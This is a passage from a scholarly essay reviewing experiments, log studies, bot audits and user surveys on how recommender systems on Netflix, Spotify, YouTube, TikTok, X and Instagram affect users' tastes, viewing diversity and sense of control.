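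Two weeks may also be too short to show the lasting effect. For *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization*, Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 7,750 students on an app that helps Indian children learn English. Personalising one section raised engagement there by 60 per cent and across the app by 14 per cent. In a longer follow-up, the gains came mostly in each child's first weeks and then shrank, apparently because the children used up the material that suited them best. If podcasts work the same way, someone shown mostly true crime in the first two weeks might try other genres in the third month, after the experiment had ended.

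### Films that people had not yet seen

A recommendation could work by bringing a title to someone's attention or by convincing her that she would like it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated these two effects on MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films but does not show them. They followed over 1,000 users for six months.

For each user, the researchers took the 750 films that the site would have recommended most highly and divided them at random into three groups. The site could recommend films only from the first group. The researchers asked users how good they expected films in the first and second groups to be, and how sure they were, but did not ask about the third group. Since the site predicted that the user would like all 750 films, differences between the groups could not come from taste.

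Users watched about 12 of every 1,000 films in the third group. Asking users about a film raised this to 14, while recommending it raised it to 30. Recommendations therefore did much more than remind people that a film existed. When users had been unsure about a film, a recommendation made them surer and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction, but it added little when they already had a firm opinion. A revised version, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Goncalves and colleagues, 2024), reports that information mattered most to less experienced consumers.

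In the laboratory experiments with sitcoms and jokes, false predictions pulled people's ratings towards them. The MovieLens users saw real predictions, and it is sensible to form expectations from these if they are usually right. If autonomy means responding to reasons, a recommendation that works this way is closer to a friend's advice than to a trap. Recommending a film also made users more likely to open the page with its details, which they did for 57 of every 1,000 recommended films, compared with 12 in the group that the researchers left alone. Asking users about a film did not change how often they opened its page.

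After watching a film, users also became more certain about similar films, and people are more likely to watch films they feel certain about. This may help explain the narrowing that worries critics. The crime-drama viewer may keep choosing crime dramas because she knows what she will get, even if her service shows her plenty of other things. A recommendation alone did not make users more certain about similar films, so it would have to get her to watch a different kind of film before she became more certain about others like it.

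MovieLens earns nothing by steering its users, so the experiment shows how recommendations work when a site has no commercial reason to mislead. A company promoting its own productions could exploit the same trust. Users who go to a website for film recommendations may also be more interested in predictions than someone choosing a film when tired after work.

### Feeds in order of time

Instead of ranking a feed, social media companies can show posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), researchers moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to such a feed during the 2020 American election. The users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. The researchers found no detectable effect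 on political attitudes.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that ranking may affect what people think as well as how long they stay. In 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Because some participants had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, the experiment could test switches in both directions, unlike the Meta study. The researchers did not need the company's cooperation, since any user could switch between the feeds.

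Turning the algorithm on raised engagement and moved some political opinions to the right. Among participants who started on the chronological feed, 25.2 per cent of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Neither switch detectably changed participants' party allegiance, hostility towards the other side or wellbeing.

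The accounts that people followed help explain the difference. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts, and users who saw them began to follow conservative activists. They kept following these activists after the algorithm was turned off, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feed. Turning ranking off therefore does not return a user to where she would have been if she had never had it. The test proposed earlier for Nadia and Omar, the two invented comedy viewers, has the same problem if the "neutral" page draws on choices they made under the old one.

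The asymmetry may also reflect differences between the people who started on each feed. Only 24 per cent of participants had been using the chronological feed, and they had presumably chosen it, since the ranked one was the default. People who opt out of an algorithm may react to it differently from people who never changed the setting. Random assignment made the groups comparable within each starting feed, but it did not make users of the two starting feeds comparable with each other.

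*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed. The feed reduced engagement by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, although it increased engagement in about a third of the simulated months. Users spread their attention more evenly over accounts they already followed. But they could see only accounts they had retweeted before, so the simulation could not show whether they would have found new ones.

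Chronological feeds are a blunt comparison because they remove good and bad ranking together. Other researchers have kept ranking and changed its aim. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to move hostile and antidemocratic posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. This affected how participants felt about the opposing party. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared five alternative ranking systems with unaltered feeds. It found significant effects on polarisation, positive experiences and active time, and concluded that platforms can reduce polarisation without reducing engagement. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, however, protecting users' original tastes reduced engagement by about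 30 per cent. Reducing polarisation and protecting tastes are different aims, but the field experiment is a reason not to assume that every ranking that is better for users must be much worse for business.

### The trial that no streaming service has published

No streaming service appears to have published an experiment in which a random group of members went without personalised recommendations for months. Netflix simulated its random and popularity-based pages. Spotify's comparison group had one unpersonalised shelf for two weeks, on an otherwise personalised home page. Nobody appears to have published a follow-up that gave the personalised and unpersonalised groups the same page to see whether their tastes had diverged, or that asked them whether they were glad they had watched what they did.

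A trial like this need not reduce a platform's total engagement much. Netflix has over 300 million subscribers, according to Kellogg Insight. If it gave one million of them a page of popular titles and their engagement fell by 12 per cent, as the model predicts, engagement across the whole service would fall by about 0.04 per cent. The company might still worry that some of them would cancel. It would also learn only part of what critics want to know, because members with unpersonalised pages would still hear about films from friends with personalised ones.

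Outsiders could hardly run the autoplay experiment themselves. Piccardi and colleagues wrote that platforms "hold sole power" to study their ranking, and worked around this by using a browser extension to rearrange feeds as participants read them. That method is much harder to apply to the autoplay experiment because nearly everyone in it used a television, and a browser extension cannot change what appears on a television screen.

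## Usage records and outside audits

Researchers who cannot change a recommender can still study what it shows people and what they do next. Platform logs cover millions of users, but people who follow recommendations may differ from people who ignore them. Some researchers instead ask users to request their personal histories from a company and donate them, so the sample includes only volunteers. Others run bots, whose every click they can control, but bots have no tastes, so they cannot be used to test directly whether a service satisfies or changes a person's tastes.

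### Spotify listening with and without recommendations

The simplest way to use a log is to count clicks on recommendations. Such counts suggest that recommenders generate roughly 10 to 30 per cent of activity on websites. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) argues that these figures probably overstate the effect, because people would have made some of the visits anyway. Netflix's figure of 80 per cent has the same weakness.

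*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) used logs to study how varied people's listening is. Its main data covered over 100 million users, who played songs about 70 billion times in four weeks of July 2019. The researchers measured variety with a map of songs that Spotify had built from more than 850 million playlists, most of them made by users. Songs that people often put in the same playlist are close together on the map.

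The map represents each song as an arrow. A listener's score is the average similarity between each song she played and the average of those songs, so a higher score means narrower listening. If she plays two songs equally often, and their arrows are the same length, she scores 0.98 when the arrows are 20 degrees apart and 0.71 when they are at right angles.

For each user, Anderson and colleagues separately scored how varied two kinds of listening were. "Organic" plays came from searches, the user's own collection or other users' playlists. "Programmed" plays came from radio stations, charts, and playlists put together by Spotify's software or editors. For the vast majority of users, the programmed plays were less varied.

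A narrow set of recommended songs can still broaden what someone hears. A listener whose own collection is all folk and rock might start a jazz station. The songs it recommends are all jazz, but without them she would hear no jazz. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that people may also use recommendations when they want more of the same and explore by themselves at other times. The measure may also exaggerate the difference, because at least one of Spotify's rankings picks songs close to the user's average on the same map.

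Anderson and colleagues also compared people whose overall listening had broadened over a year with people whose listening had narrowed. Those who had broadened relied more on their own collections and playlists, and less on radio, charts and editors' playlists. The researchers describe this as a shift away from recommendations, although their figures compare the two groups only at the end of the year and do not show how either group's habits changed. They do not claim that recommendations caused the difference, because someone who becomes keener on music might both build more playlists and explore more styles.

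Spotify listeners with narrow taste were also more likely to leave the service. Among the least active subscribers, those with the narrowest taste were 25 percentage points more likely to have left a year later than those with the broadest. If narrow listening itself drives people away, Spotify has a commercial reason to encourage broader listening.

A short test could still favour the opposite policy. For one week, Spotify varied how it ranked songs in playlists such as "All Out 80s" for 540,000 users of its free version. Ranking songs by how closely they matched the user's taste, instead of by popularity, raised plays by 26 per cent among narrow listeners and 10 per cent among broad ones. A company that considered only these plays would give the narrowest listeners more of what they already knew.

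Hansen, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021) found a similar conflict in *Shifting Consumption towards Diverse Content on Music Streaming Platforms*, written largely by Spotify researchers. Their recommendation models raised satisfaction but reduced diversity, so the researchers tried several ways of building diversity into the models. Recommended music is therefore probably narrow partly because of how the software chooses, and not only because of who uses it.

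### Four kinds of listener on Deezer

Anderson and colleagues counted recommendations from software and human editors together. *Follow the guides* (Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues, 2021) separated them, using records of about 51 million plays during 2019 by 8,639 randomly chosen French subscribers to the music service Deezer. The researchers sorted subscribers into four groups by how they usually reached songs.

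| Group | Share of subscribers | Plays the user chose | Plays an algorithm chose | Plays editors chose | New songs per 100 plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very independent | 62% | 94% | 2% | 4% | 28 |
| Fairly independent | 19% | 70% | 23% | 7% | 38 |
| Reliant on algorithms | 11% | 36% | 58% | 6% | 39 |
| Reliant on editors | 8% | 55% | 7% | 38% | 41 |

The three columns showing who chose the plays describe a typical member of each group. A song counts as new the first time a listener plays it during the year.

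The people who used recommendations least repeated themselves most. This finding and the Spotify result can both be true because the two studies measured different things. Someone who plays 100 different techno tracks once each never repeats a song but would count as narrow on Spotify's map, while someone who plays one song from each of ten genres, ten times each, would count as broad. Recommendations could therefore introduce more new songs while keeping to fewer styles.

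Algorithms favoured less popular artists, while editors favoured more popular ones. Villermet and colleagues divided artists by popularity into four groups with equal numbers of plays. The most popular group had 73 artists and the least popular had more than 160,000. Algorithms chose 9 per cent of plays for the top 73 and between 15 and 18 per cent for the other groups. Editors chose 8 per cent in the two more popular groups and 5 per cent in the rest. Even very independent listeners, who played a lot of stars, tended to hear less popular artists when an algorithm chose, so the difference is unlikely to come only from the kind of person who uses each feature.

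The researchers also compared subscribers with French radio stations. Most groups of subscribers repeated songs less than most stations did, but two public stations, FIP and France Musique, repeated songs less than any group of subscribers. Knight expects human editors to keep listeners interested for longer than algorithms do, but the differences between stations suggest that this would depend heavily on who the editors are.

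It is also hard to tell from logs what counts as the user's own choice. If a user discovers a song through a recommendation and saves it, both studies treat her later plays from her collection as her own choices. That is reasonable for measuring who started each play, but it hides any lasting influence the recommendation had on her taste.

Earlier research on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, had also found that users differed. In *Exploring the Filter Bubble*, Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014) measured how similar films were by comparing the tags users had given them. The site's recommendations became slightly narrower over time. People who watched the recommended films narrowed their viewing less than people who did not, and gave films higher ratings.

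The research group announced this finding as *Taking Recommendations Improves Consumption Diversity*. That is a stronger claim than the finding that people who followed recommendations narrowed their range of films less than others did. Those people may also have been more open to new films from the start. The later MovieLens experiment by Aridor and colleagues avoided that problem by randomly choosing which films the site could recommend.

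### How much of a TikTok feed follows from past behaviour

TikTok's main feed picks one video after another, so the user has much less to choose between than on a Netflix home page. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) drew on histories from 347 people who had requested their data from the company, and analysed the first 1,000 recommended videos for each of the 220 whose histories were long enough.

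The researchers looked for links between each video and what the person had done before. For example, a video might share a hashtag with one of the previous 50 that the person had liked or watched to the end, or come from a creator who had appeared recently. Slightly more than half of the videos had at least one such link. Some links occur by chance, since about 20 per cent of the videos still had one when the researchers shuffled them among users.

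Vombatkere and colleagues therefore estimate that TikTok picked between 30 and 50 per cent of the videos for the user's interests. The lower figure comes from subtracting all the chance links from the total. This is probably too low, because a video picked for a user's interests could also have matched by chance. Suppose every video picked for the user's interests had a link, and 20 per cent of the others did too. If half of the feed had links, 37.5 per cent of it would have been picked for the user's interests, since 37.5 + 0.2 × 62.5 = 50.

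Much of the feed did not simply repeat what people had responded to before, which counts against the idea that TikTok shows people only more of the same. But TikTok also chose the other videos, so they may widen what users see without giving them more control over it. TikTok could also have tailored those videos in ways that hashtags and creators do not reveal, and the researchers accept that their estimate may sometimes be too low.

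The share of videos linked to past behaviour varied widely between donors. It was 74 per cent in the quarter of donors with the strongest links and 31 per cent in the quarter with the weakest. The first group liked 14 per cent of their videos and the second 3 per cent. Some of the difference in links comes from the method, because a person who never likes anything cannot produce a link to a liked video. The donors may also not have been typical TikTok users.

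The researchers also ran five bots that followed simple rules, such as watching half of the videos to the end and skipping the others. On average, 31 per cent of the bots' videos had a link. An audit that used only these bots would have made TikTok look much less personalised than it was for real people.

These findings may also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests and found that many results were hard to reproduce and did not stay valid for long. When test accounts liked videos, TikTok first showed them a wide range of topics, then concentrated on their known interests after around 1,000 videos. If real accounts follow the same pattern, Vombatkere and colleagues measured this early stage, and long-standing users may have narrower feeds.

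### Bots that take over a real person's history

If a bot that always plays the video YouTube recommends ends up watching one-sided political videos, that alone doesn't show that YouTube made anyone's viewing more one-sided. A real person with the same history might have chosen even more partisan videos without the recommendations.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compares what real users watched with what bots watched by following YouTube's recommendations. The study used 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users, chosen to include many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other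 three followed fixed rules. One played the top video in the sidebar, another a random sidebar video, and the third a random video from the home page.

The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel. For people who watched mostly centrist videos, the four bots' viewing ended up similar. For heavy viewers of far-right videos, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real users had watched. Home-page recommendations were the most moderate.

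In a second experiment, bots watched far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, whether the bot had previously watched 30 of them or 120. The home page adapted more slowly after the longer history, and a few far-right videos still appeared there 90 videos after the switch. Past viewing therefore did not permanently determine what these accounts were recommended, but the bots had to completely change what they watched.

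A pull towards the political centre is reassuring to people worried about extremism, but a similar pull in entertainment could be a loss if a service replaced unusual videos with popular ones. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also checked for this and found no consistent effect on the popularity of the videos the bots watched. They did not measure how many different subjects those videos covered, so the experiment provides little evidence about the crime-drama viewer.

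The method also treats the real person's later viewing as evidence of her own preferences. If YouTube had already spent years changing what she wanted, as Omar's service did in the simulated example, the comparison would treat her changed taste as her own. Researchers can use bots to measure what a recommender adds to an existing taste, but not to learn how the person came to have it. The experiment's results apply only to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less borderline content.

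### Buttons for unwanted videos

Those bots got YouTube to change its recommendations by watching something else. YouTube also has buttons for rejecting videos, which should take less effort. To find out whether they work, the Mozilla Foundation recruited volunteers for an experiment that Ricks and McCrosky describe in *Does This Button Work?*

Mozilla's *Quantitative study* covers 22,722 volunteers who took part between December 2021 and June 2022. They installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on YouTube's videos. A random draw decided which kind of feedback the button sent to YouTube. For one group it sent nothing, although those people could not tell. Of the volunteers, 6,147 rejected at least one video. Research assistants judged whether YouTube's later recommendations were too similar to the rejected videos.

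| Feedback sent to YouTube | Similar recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports that, in the group whose button sent no feedback, about 2.3 per cent of later recommendations were similar to a rejected video. If the percentages in the table held for all recommendations, "Don't recommend channel" would reduce the number of similar videos from 23 in every 1,000 to 13, and "Not interested" would reduce it to about 20. This is only a rough guide, because the research assistants mostly judged pairs of videos that Mozilla's software had selected.

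YouTube objected that Mozilla had not considered how YouTube's controls work, according to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*. The objection is partly fair, because someone who rejects one video about the war in Ukraine may still want other news about it, and Mozilla accepted that a single rejection should not necessarily remove a whole topic. "Don't recommend channel" promises only to stop recommending one channel. By that standard it did much better, since the share of later recommendations from the rejected channel fell from about 0.4 to 0.1 per cent. Even so, a user who had rejected a channel might reasonably expect no further recommendations from it.

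*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) used bots that each watched many videos on one topic, then repeatedly tried a single method of getting rid of that topic. Pressing "Not interested" on home-page recommendations worked best, removing 88 per cent of recommendations on the topic on average, whereas Mozilla's figure for the same button was 11 per cent.

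The two figures measure different outcomes, since Liu and colleagues counted videos on a topic and Mozilla counted videos similar to a particular one. Persistence probably matters too. The Mozilla volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each on average and otherwise used YouTube as usual, so they may have kept watching the kind of video they had rejected. The bots kept pressing the button and did not go back to earlier viewing patterns.

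A more recent test of TikTok suggests that users who want to stop seeing a topic may have to keep rejecting it. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used test accounts to send the app both deliberate feedback and ordinary viewing signals. "Not interested" was the most effective form of deliberate feedback, but TikTok had made it hard to find in the interface. Once the accounts stopped rejecting a topic, it came to dominate many of their feeds again.

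In a survey by Liu and colleagues, 44 per cent of respondents did not know that YouTube's "Not interested" button existed. Of those who did, 83 per cent had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. So about 46 per cent of all respondents had used the button this way. Even if the button works in a test with bots, it does not help the other 54 per cent.

Low use of feedback controls may not mean that people are satisfied. YouTube's own controls took at least two clicks from a recommendation, while Mozilla's button took one. After Mozilla excluded the heaviest users of feedback, volunteers with the extra button sent 50 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 23 among those without it. The easier control did not noticeably reduce the number of videos people watched in this experiment.

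### Editing the list of interests

Users can press "Not interested" only after an unwanted video appears. In December 2025, Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm", which lets them state their interests beforehand. It summarizes the interests that the software has inferred from their activity and lets them type in other topics, according to Arab News' *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025). The feature first covered Reels, Instagram's short videos, for users in the United States. Instagram later offered it to English-language users worldwide and extended it to the main feed in June 2026, as Bell (2026) reports in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*.

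A list like this partly answers Hildebrandt's complaint that people cannot dispute predictions they do not see. Farah, the woman in Brown's example who misread her feed, could have found an inferred interest in conservative religious content on the list and removed it. But unless the list also included reasons, she would not have known that the software inferred this interest from her address.

A list like this would also let Joan ask for fewer thrillers. Her request is harder to follow if she plays a thriller that same night. If the software gives more weight to what she plays than to what she asked for, it will start recommending thrillers again, just as unwanted topics returned on TikTok.

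No independent experiment on "Your Algorithm" appears to have tested this. A reporter who tried it for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* was surprised at how quickly the feed seemed to adjust, although the software had labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. But someone who has just asked for snowboarding will probably notice every snowboarding clip, including those the feed would have shown her anyway. Researchers could use Mozilla's method, giving some users a version of the control that accepts their requests but doesn't act on them.

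Tests of TikTok give some reason to think that users can get more of a topic by asking for it. *AutoLike* (2025) describes software that liked videos on a chosen topic, which led TikTok to recommend more of them than it did to a comparison account. But the software had to keep finding and liking suitable videos, and TikTok sometimes stopped it from watching more, as a suspected bot. A typed request would take much less effort if the service acted on it for long enough.

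Meta, which owns Instagram, also decides which requests its controls accept. Engadget's reporter found that users could not ask for fewer adverts, and according to Bell, they could not ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Later in June, Instagram tested new ways to reach the control, but *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the tests still left out some of users' biggest requests. In November, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) again described the control as a way to opt in or out of topics.

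Meta offers some of the missing options elsewhere. Its *User Control* lists a Friends tab for Reels, which shows videos that friends have posted, liked or commented on. On Threads, Meta's text-based app, people can build a feed from topics or accounts they select. Instagram users who want to see more of their friends can open the Friends tab each time, but they cannot use "Your Algorithm" to make it their default feed.

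## What users say about control

Several research groups have asked users of YouTube, Netflix and TikTok whether they feel in control of what they watch, because viewing records can't show this.

### The features people credit and blame

For *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Kai Lukoff and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to survey 120 Americans who used YouTube for at least three hours a week. Each person named three things about the mobile app that made them feel most in control of how they spent their time on YouTube, and three that made them feel least in control.

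Of the 720 answers, 112 had no real content and another 141 were not about the app's design. The researchers sorted the remaining 467 by feature. The table lists the nine features that people mentioned at least 15 times.

| Feature | Answers saying less control | Answers saying more control |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations, all answers | 99 | 29 |
| – irrelevant recommendations | 42 | 0 |
| – relevant recommendations | 24 | 21 |
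| – settings for recommendations | 33 | 8 |
| Adverts | 54 | 1 |
| Autoplay | 28 | 4 |
| Search | 12 | 24 |
| Playlists | 0 | 39 |
| Subscriptions to channels | 0 | 35 |
| Viewing history and statistics | 2 | 26 |
| Play and pause controls | 3 | 21 |
| Notifications | 8 | 7 |

More accurate predictions would address the 42 complaints about irrelevant recommendations, but not the 24 about relevant ones. The people who complained about relevant recommendations mostly liked the videos but objected to getting too many, or to getting them at the wrong time, such as church videos late at night. Lukoff and colleagues argue that YouTube is good at finding the video a person is most likely to watch, but doesn't account for whether the person would rather be doing something else.

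Like autoplay, a YouTube playlist plays one video after another without waiting for the user, but nobody complained about playlists. Someone who builds a playlist has decided what will play, and respondents described the end of the list as a good place to stop. With autoplay, one respondent said, the app would "start acting before I've told it to do anything". So people seem to mind videos starting automatically much less when they have chosen what plays and when it ends.

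Most answers about settings were complaints that people could not change what YouTube recommended, how much it recommended, or where the recommendations appeared. Three people liked being able to mark a video "Not interested". One used it to hide videos that were tempting but not educational.

Everyone had to name three things that lowered their control, even people who were quite content. The counts therefore show which features people blame, not how many people feel out of control. The question was also about time, so someone could blame recommendations for a long evening and still think she chose each video herself.

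### Looking for a recipe and looking for a distraction

The researchers then held individual design sessions with 13 YouTube users in Seattle. Participants drew changes to the app that would make them feel more in control, and others that would make them feel less in control. They also ranked three versions of each of several features. The home page, for example, had unlimited recommendations in one version, three and a button for more in another, and none in the third.

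Participants' preferences depended on why they were opening YouTube. People who wanted to cook a particular dish or solve a Rubik's Cube preferred a page where they could search undisturbed. One removed recommendations from their drawing of the page altogether because they would only get in the way. People who wanted to unwind preferred YouTube to suggest what to watch. One participant complained that having to search would take more time, and couldn't decide whether a page without recommendations gave them control or took it away. Research on television had already found a similar difference between watching to learn and watching to pass the time.

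Participants didn't think that more options meant more control. When they drew an app that would take control away, they filled the screen with recommendations that scrolled forever. One compared an app that hides information about its videos to Costco, which has no signs to tell shoppers where the cookies are. Another sketched a home page where the software would predict six categories based on the user's interests, and the user would pick one before seeing any videos.

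A general question such as "Do you want more control?" is hard to answer when people use the same service for different purposes. Suppose someone opens YouTube ten times a week, three times to look something up and seven times to relax. She may truthfully say that she prefers a page full of recommendations, even though it gets in her way the three times she is looking something up.

The sessions had only 13 participants, all reacting to drawings, so they can't show how common each preference is. The researchers had also asked participants to think about control, which may have made it seem more important than it does in everyday use. Participants still described times when they wanted to give up control, even though the discussion was about gaining it.

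Lukoff and colleagues suggest that YouTube could predict whether a visitor has something specific in mind, and hide or show recommendations accordingly. But then the software would also decide whether the user gets to choose. In later work, the group proposed starting everyone with a search box. A search for "fat tire" would keep recommendations hidden, while a search for "standup comedy" would bring them up. This still involves a prediction, but only after the user has typed a search.

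### Three versions of YouTube, a week each

The group tested some of these ideas in an Android app that played YouTube videos. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues, 2023) began with a survey of 606 American YouTube users recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Forty per cent said they were "currently trying to take more control" over how they spent time on YouTube, and another 12 per cent planned to try within six months.

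The researchers asked 48 per cent of their sample, "Do you currently feel in control of how you spend time on YouTube?" Those who said yes made up 45 per cent of the whole sample, and only 3 per cent said no or were unsure. The researchers didn't ask the other 52 per cent this question, so the results don't show that they felt out of control.

A later survey also asked, "What, if anything, do you want to change about your YouTube use?" Seven in ten people named something. Of their 817 goals, 37 per cent were to spend less time on YouTube and 51 per cent were to watch more or less of some kind of video. Only 3 or 4 per cent were to see or watch fewer recommendations, although recommendations were the most common complaint in the earlier survey. This may be because the earlier survey asked what in the app reduced people's control, whereas this one asked about their own habits, which prompts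 people to think about what they should do differently.

About 5 per cent of the goals were to watch something new or more varied. So some people notice the narrowing that worries critics, but few list it among the things they want to change. Critics could reply that the crime-drama viewer wouldn't ask for mountaineering films because she doesn't know what she is missing. Neither survey had a representative sample. Both relied on paid online participants, and the second had a larger share of young people than the American population.

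For the field test, the researchers chose 46 people who were already changing their use of YouTube or about to. Each tried three versions of the app for a week apiece:

- The recommendations-first version had an endless home page, related videos and autoplay.
- The search-first version hid recommendations unless the user turned on a category, and had no related videos or autoplay.
- The switchable version let people move between the two whenever they liked.

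After using the app, participants rated that session from 1 to 7. The table gives medians.

| | Recommendations first | Search first | Switchable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Fit with personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Minutes in the app that week | 117 | 145 | 107 |
| Videos started | 16.5 | 11 | 11 |
| Searches | 5.5 | 10 | 4.5 |

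The recommendations-first version did worst on all three ratings. The switchable version scored higher than the search-first one, but only the difference in satisfaction was statistically significant. Participants always used the switchable version last, so they may have liked it better partly because they had got used to the app.

A bigger problem is that the recommendations were not personalised. YouTube restricts access to people's viewing histories, so everyone saw videos that were popular in the United States. The researchers also added the word "viral" to every search in the recommendations-first version to make the results more distracting. One participant who wanted Spanish-language music videos could not find them. Since irrelevant recommendations make people feel less in control, the low ratings may reflect the poor quality of these recommendations more than the presence of recommendations.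 Lukoff and colleagues expect personalised recommendations would have satisfied people more but fitted their goals less well. The test is better evidence that people like being able to switch than that accurate prediction harms them.

People spent more time in the search-first version than in the recommendations-first one, but felt more in control. One participant said they had spent more time but that "the quality of it felt better". The researchers didn't measure whether participants used ordinary YouTube less that week, so total viewing may not have risen. Even if it did, the extra minutes alone wouldn't show whether people had more or less control.

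### What Netflix viewers like and resent

Netflix viewers describe similar mixed feelings. For *Don't Let Netflix Drive the Bus*, Schaffner, Stefanescu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 regular American viewers in the first half of 2022. All were under 35, and the researchers found them through a Twitter post, so the counts describe these 20 people, not Netflix members in general.

Ten of the users appreciated Netflix's recommendations, 15 had concerns about them, and at least five felt both. One user thought Netflix did an incredible job but also felt a little ashamed, and said, "I've handed so much control of my life over to Netflix." Another found the recommendations "unreasonably good" but wished they did not rely on them. Both were uneasy because the suggestions were so good that they had stopped searching on their own.

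Seventeen people used Netflix's recommendations, but only three ranked them as their favourite source, while nine ranked them as their least favourite. Eleven preferred recommendations from friends, partly because friends knew their tastes and partly because they could talk about the series afterwards. Better predictions can't provide those conversations. Participants also enjoyed finding something good by themselves, and one compared it to finding money on the street. If a service picks exactly the film a viewer would have found after a long search, it saves her time but takes away that pleasure.

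Half of respondents found autoplay convenient, especially with a series on in the background, and half disliked how easily it led them to watch more than they wanted. The viewer who felt they had to race to turn it off minded it much less between episodes than after a film, because they had chosen the series but not whatever Netflix played after the film. This fits the answers about playlists. In both cases, people seem more willing to let software carry out their own choice than make a new one for them.

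### Knowing how it works and being able to change it

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, found little sign that understanding how a recommender works makes people feel more in control. They interviewed 19 people, mostly students and professionals in technology, design and communication. Fourteen knew that likes, blocks and searches could affect what they saw, but 12 felt they had limited control. One said that understanding the algorithm "did not translate into feeling in control".

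Users may understand how a service makes recommendations without being able to influence them. A user may know, for example, that the service treats a pause as interest but have no way to tell it to ignore the pause. Nine people tried to train their feeds by clicking on some things and avoiding others. Four avoided interacting so that they would leave no traces. Like the people O'Gieblyn described, they changed their own behaviour because they couldn't change the software's directly.

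Few users had explored the settings. Some did not expect them to help, some could not find them, and one did not know they existed. People felt most in control when their actions had an immediate, visible effect. If that is generally true, a service might make users feel more in control by responding promptly to one clear request than by publishing a long explanation of its algorithm.

Wu and colleagues also showed participants an interactive mock-up, styled like TikTok, with new controls. When asked which single feature they would keep, seven people chose the option to mix random videos into their feed, either all the time or at set hours. Another seven chose switchable modes for concentrating, relaxing or finding something new. The preference for modes supports the finding that people want different amounts of control for different purposes, with a different group and a different service.

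But the mock-up had no working recommender behind it, so participants could move a slider without seeing how it would change their own feeds over a month. Their enthusiasm shows what they would like to try, but does not show whether it would give them more control.

### How far people can judge their own control

Users' own accounts are the natural evidence for their sense of agency, but it matters when they give them. Psychologists distinguish the feeling of control during an action from the judgement a person makes afterwards. The first YouTube survey collected only judgements, which people made from memory. In the field test, users gave a rating in the app soon after each session, so they relied less on memory.

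Users' accounts are less reliable about how much control they actually have, which they can overestimate or underestimate. Some feel free while a design is influencing them. In the first YouTube survey, 28 answers about feeling in control credited the person's own willpower, but only one answer about feeling less in control blamed a lack of it. The researchers suspect that people take credit for their self-control and blame the app for their lapses. If so, people who feel in control may underestimate the app's influence, and people who don't may exaggerate it.

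After a week without autoplay, one person in the field test realised it had kept them watching "far more than I ever knew". If researchers had asked about autoplay's effect before that week, this person would have given a sincere but mistaken answer. A control can also make people feel powerful even when it does nothing. *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* gives the example of people who keep pressing the "close door" button in lifts where it has no effect.

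Other users feel steered even when they are choosing well. The Netflix viewer who was ashamed of handing over control may have been watching what they would have wanted after careful thought. If autonomy depends on responding to reasons, users' shame or confidence doesn't show whether they chose autonomously, because a viewer can be sure she had good reason to watch a fourth episode and still be mistaken. Rydenfelt and colleagues point out that someone has to judge whether the person is acting on reasons that really are good.

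What users say about a feature is most useful when researchers also change the service. Researchers can ask people how the feature affects them, remove it for a random half, and ask again. If people's accounts change after they have gone without the feature, their first answers were partly guesses. If the accounts stay the same and match what people do, researchers have more reason to believe them.

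### Handing over a choice and taking it back

People often don't want to take back the choices that software makes for them, even when offered the chance, which suggests that not every such choice is a loss to them. YouTube users who had come to relax asked for recommendations. Almost everyone with the switchable app used the switch, though they could have stayed with search every time. Participants in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (2024) were split on whether the effects of autoplay outweighed its benefits.

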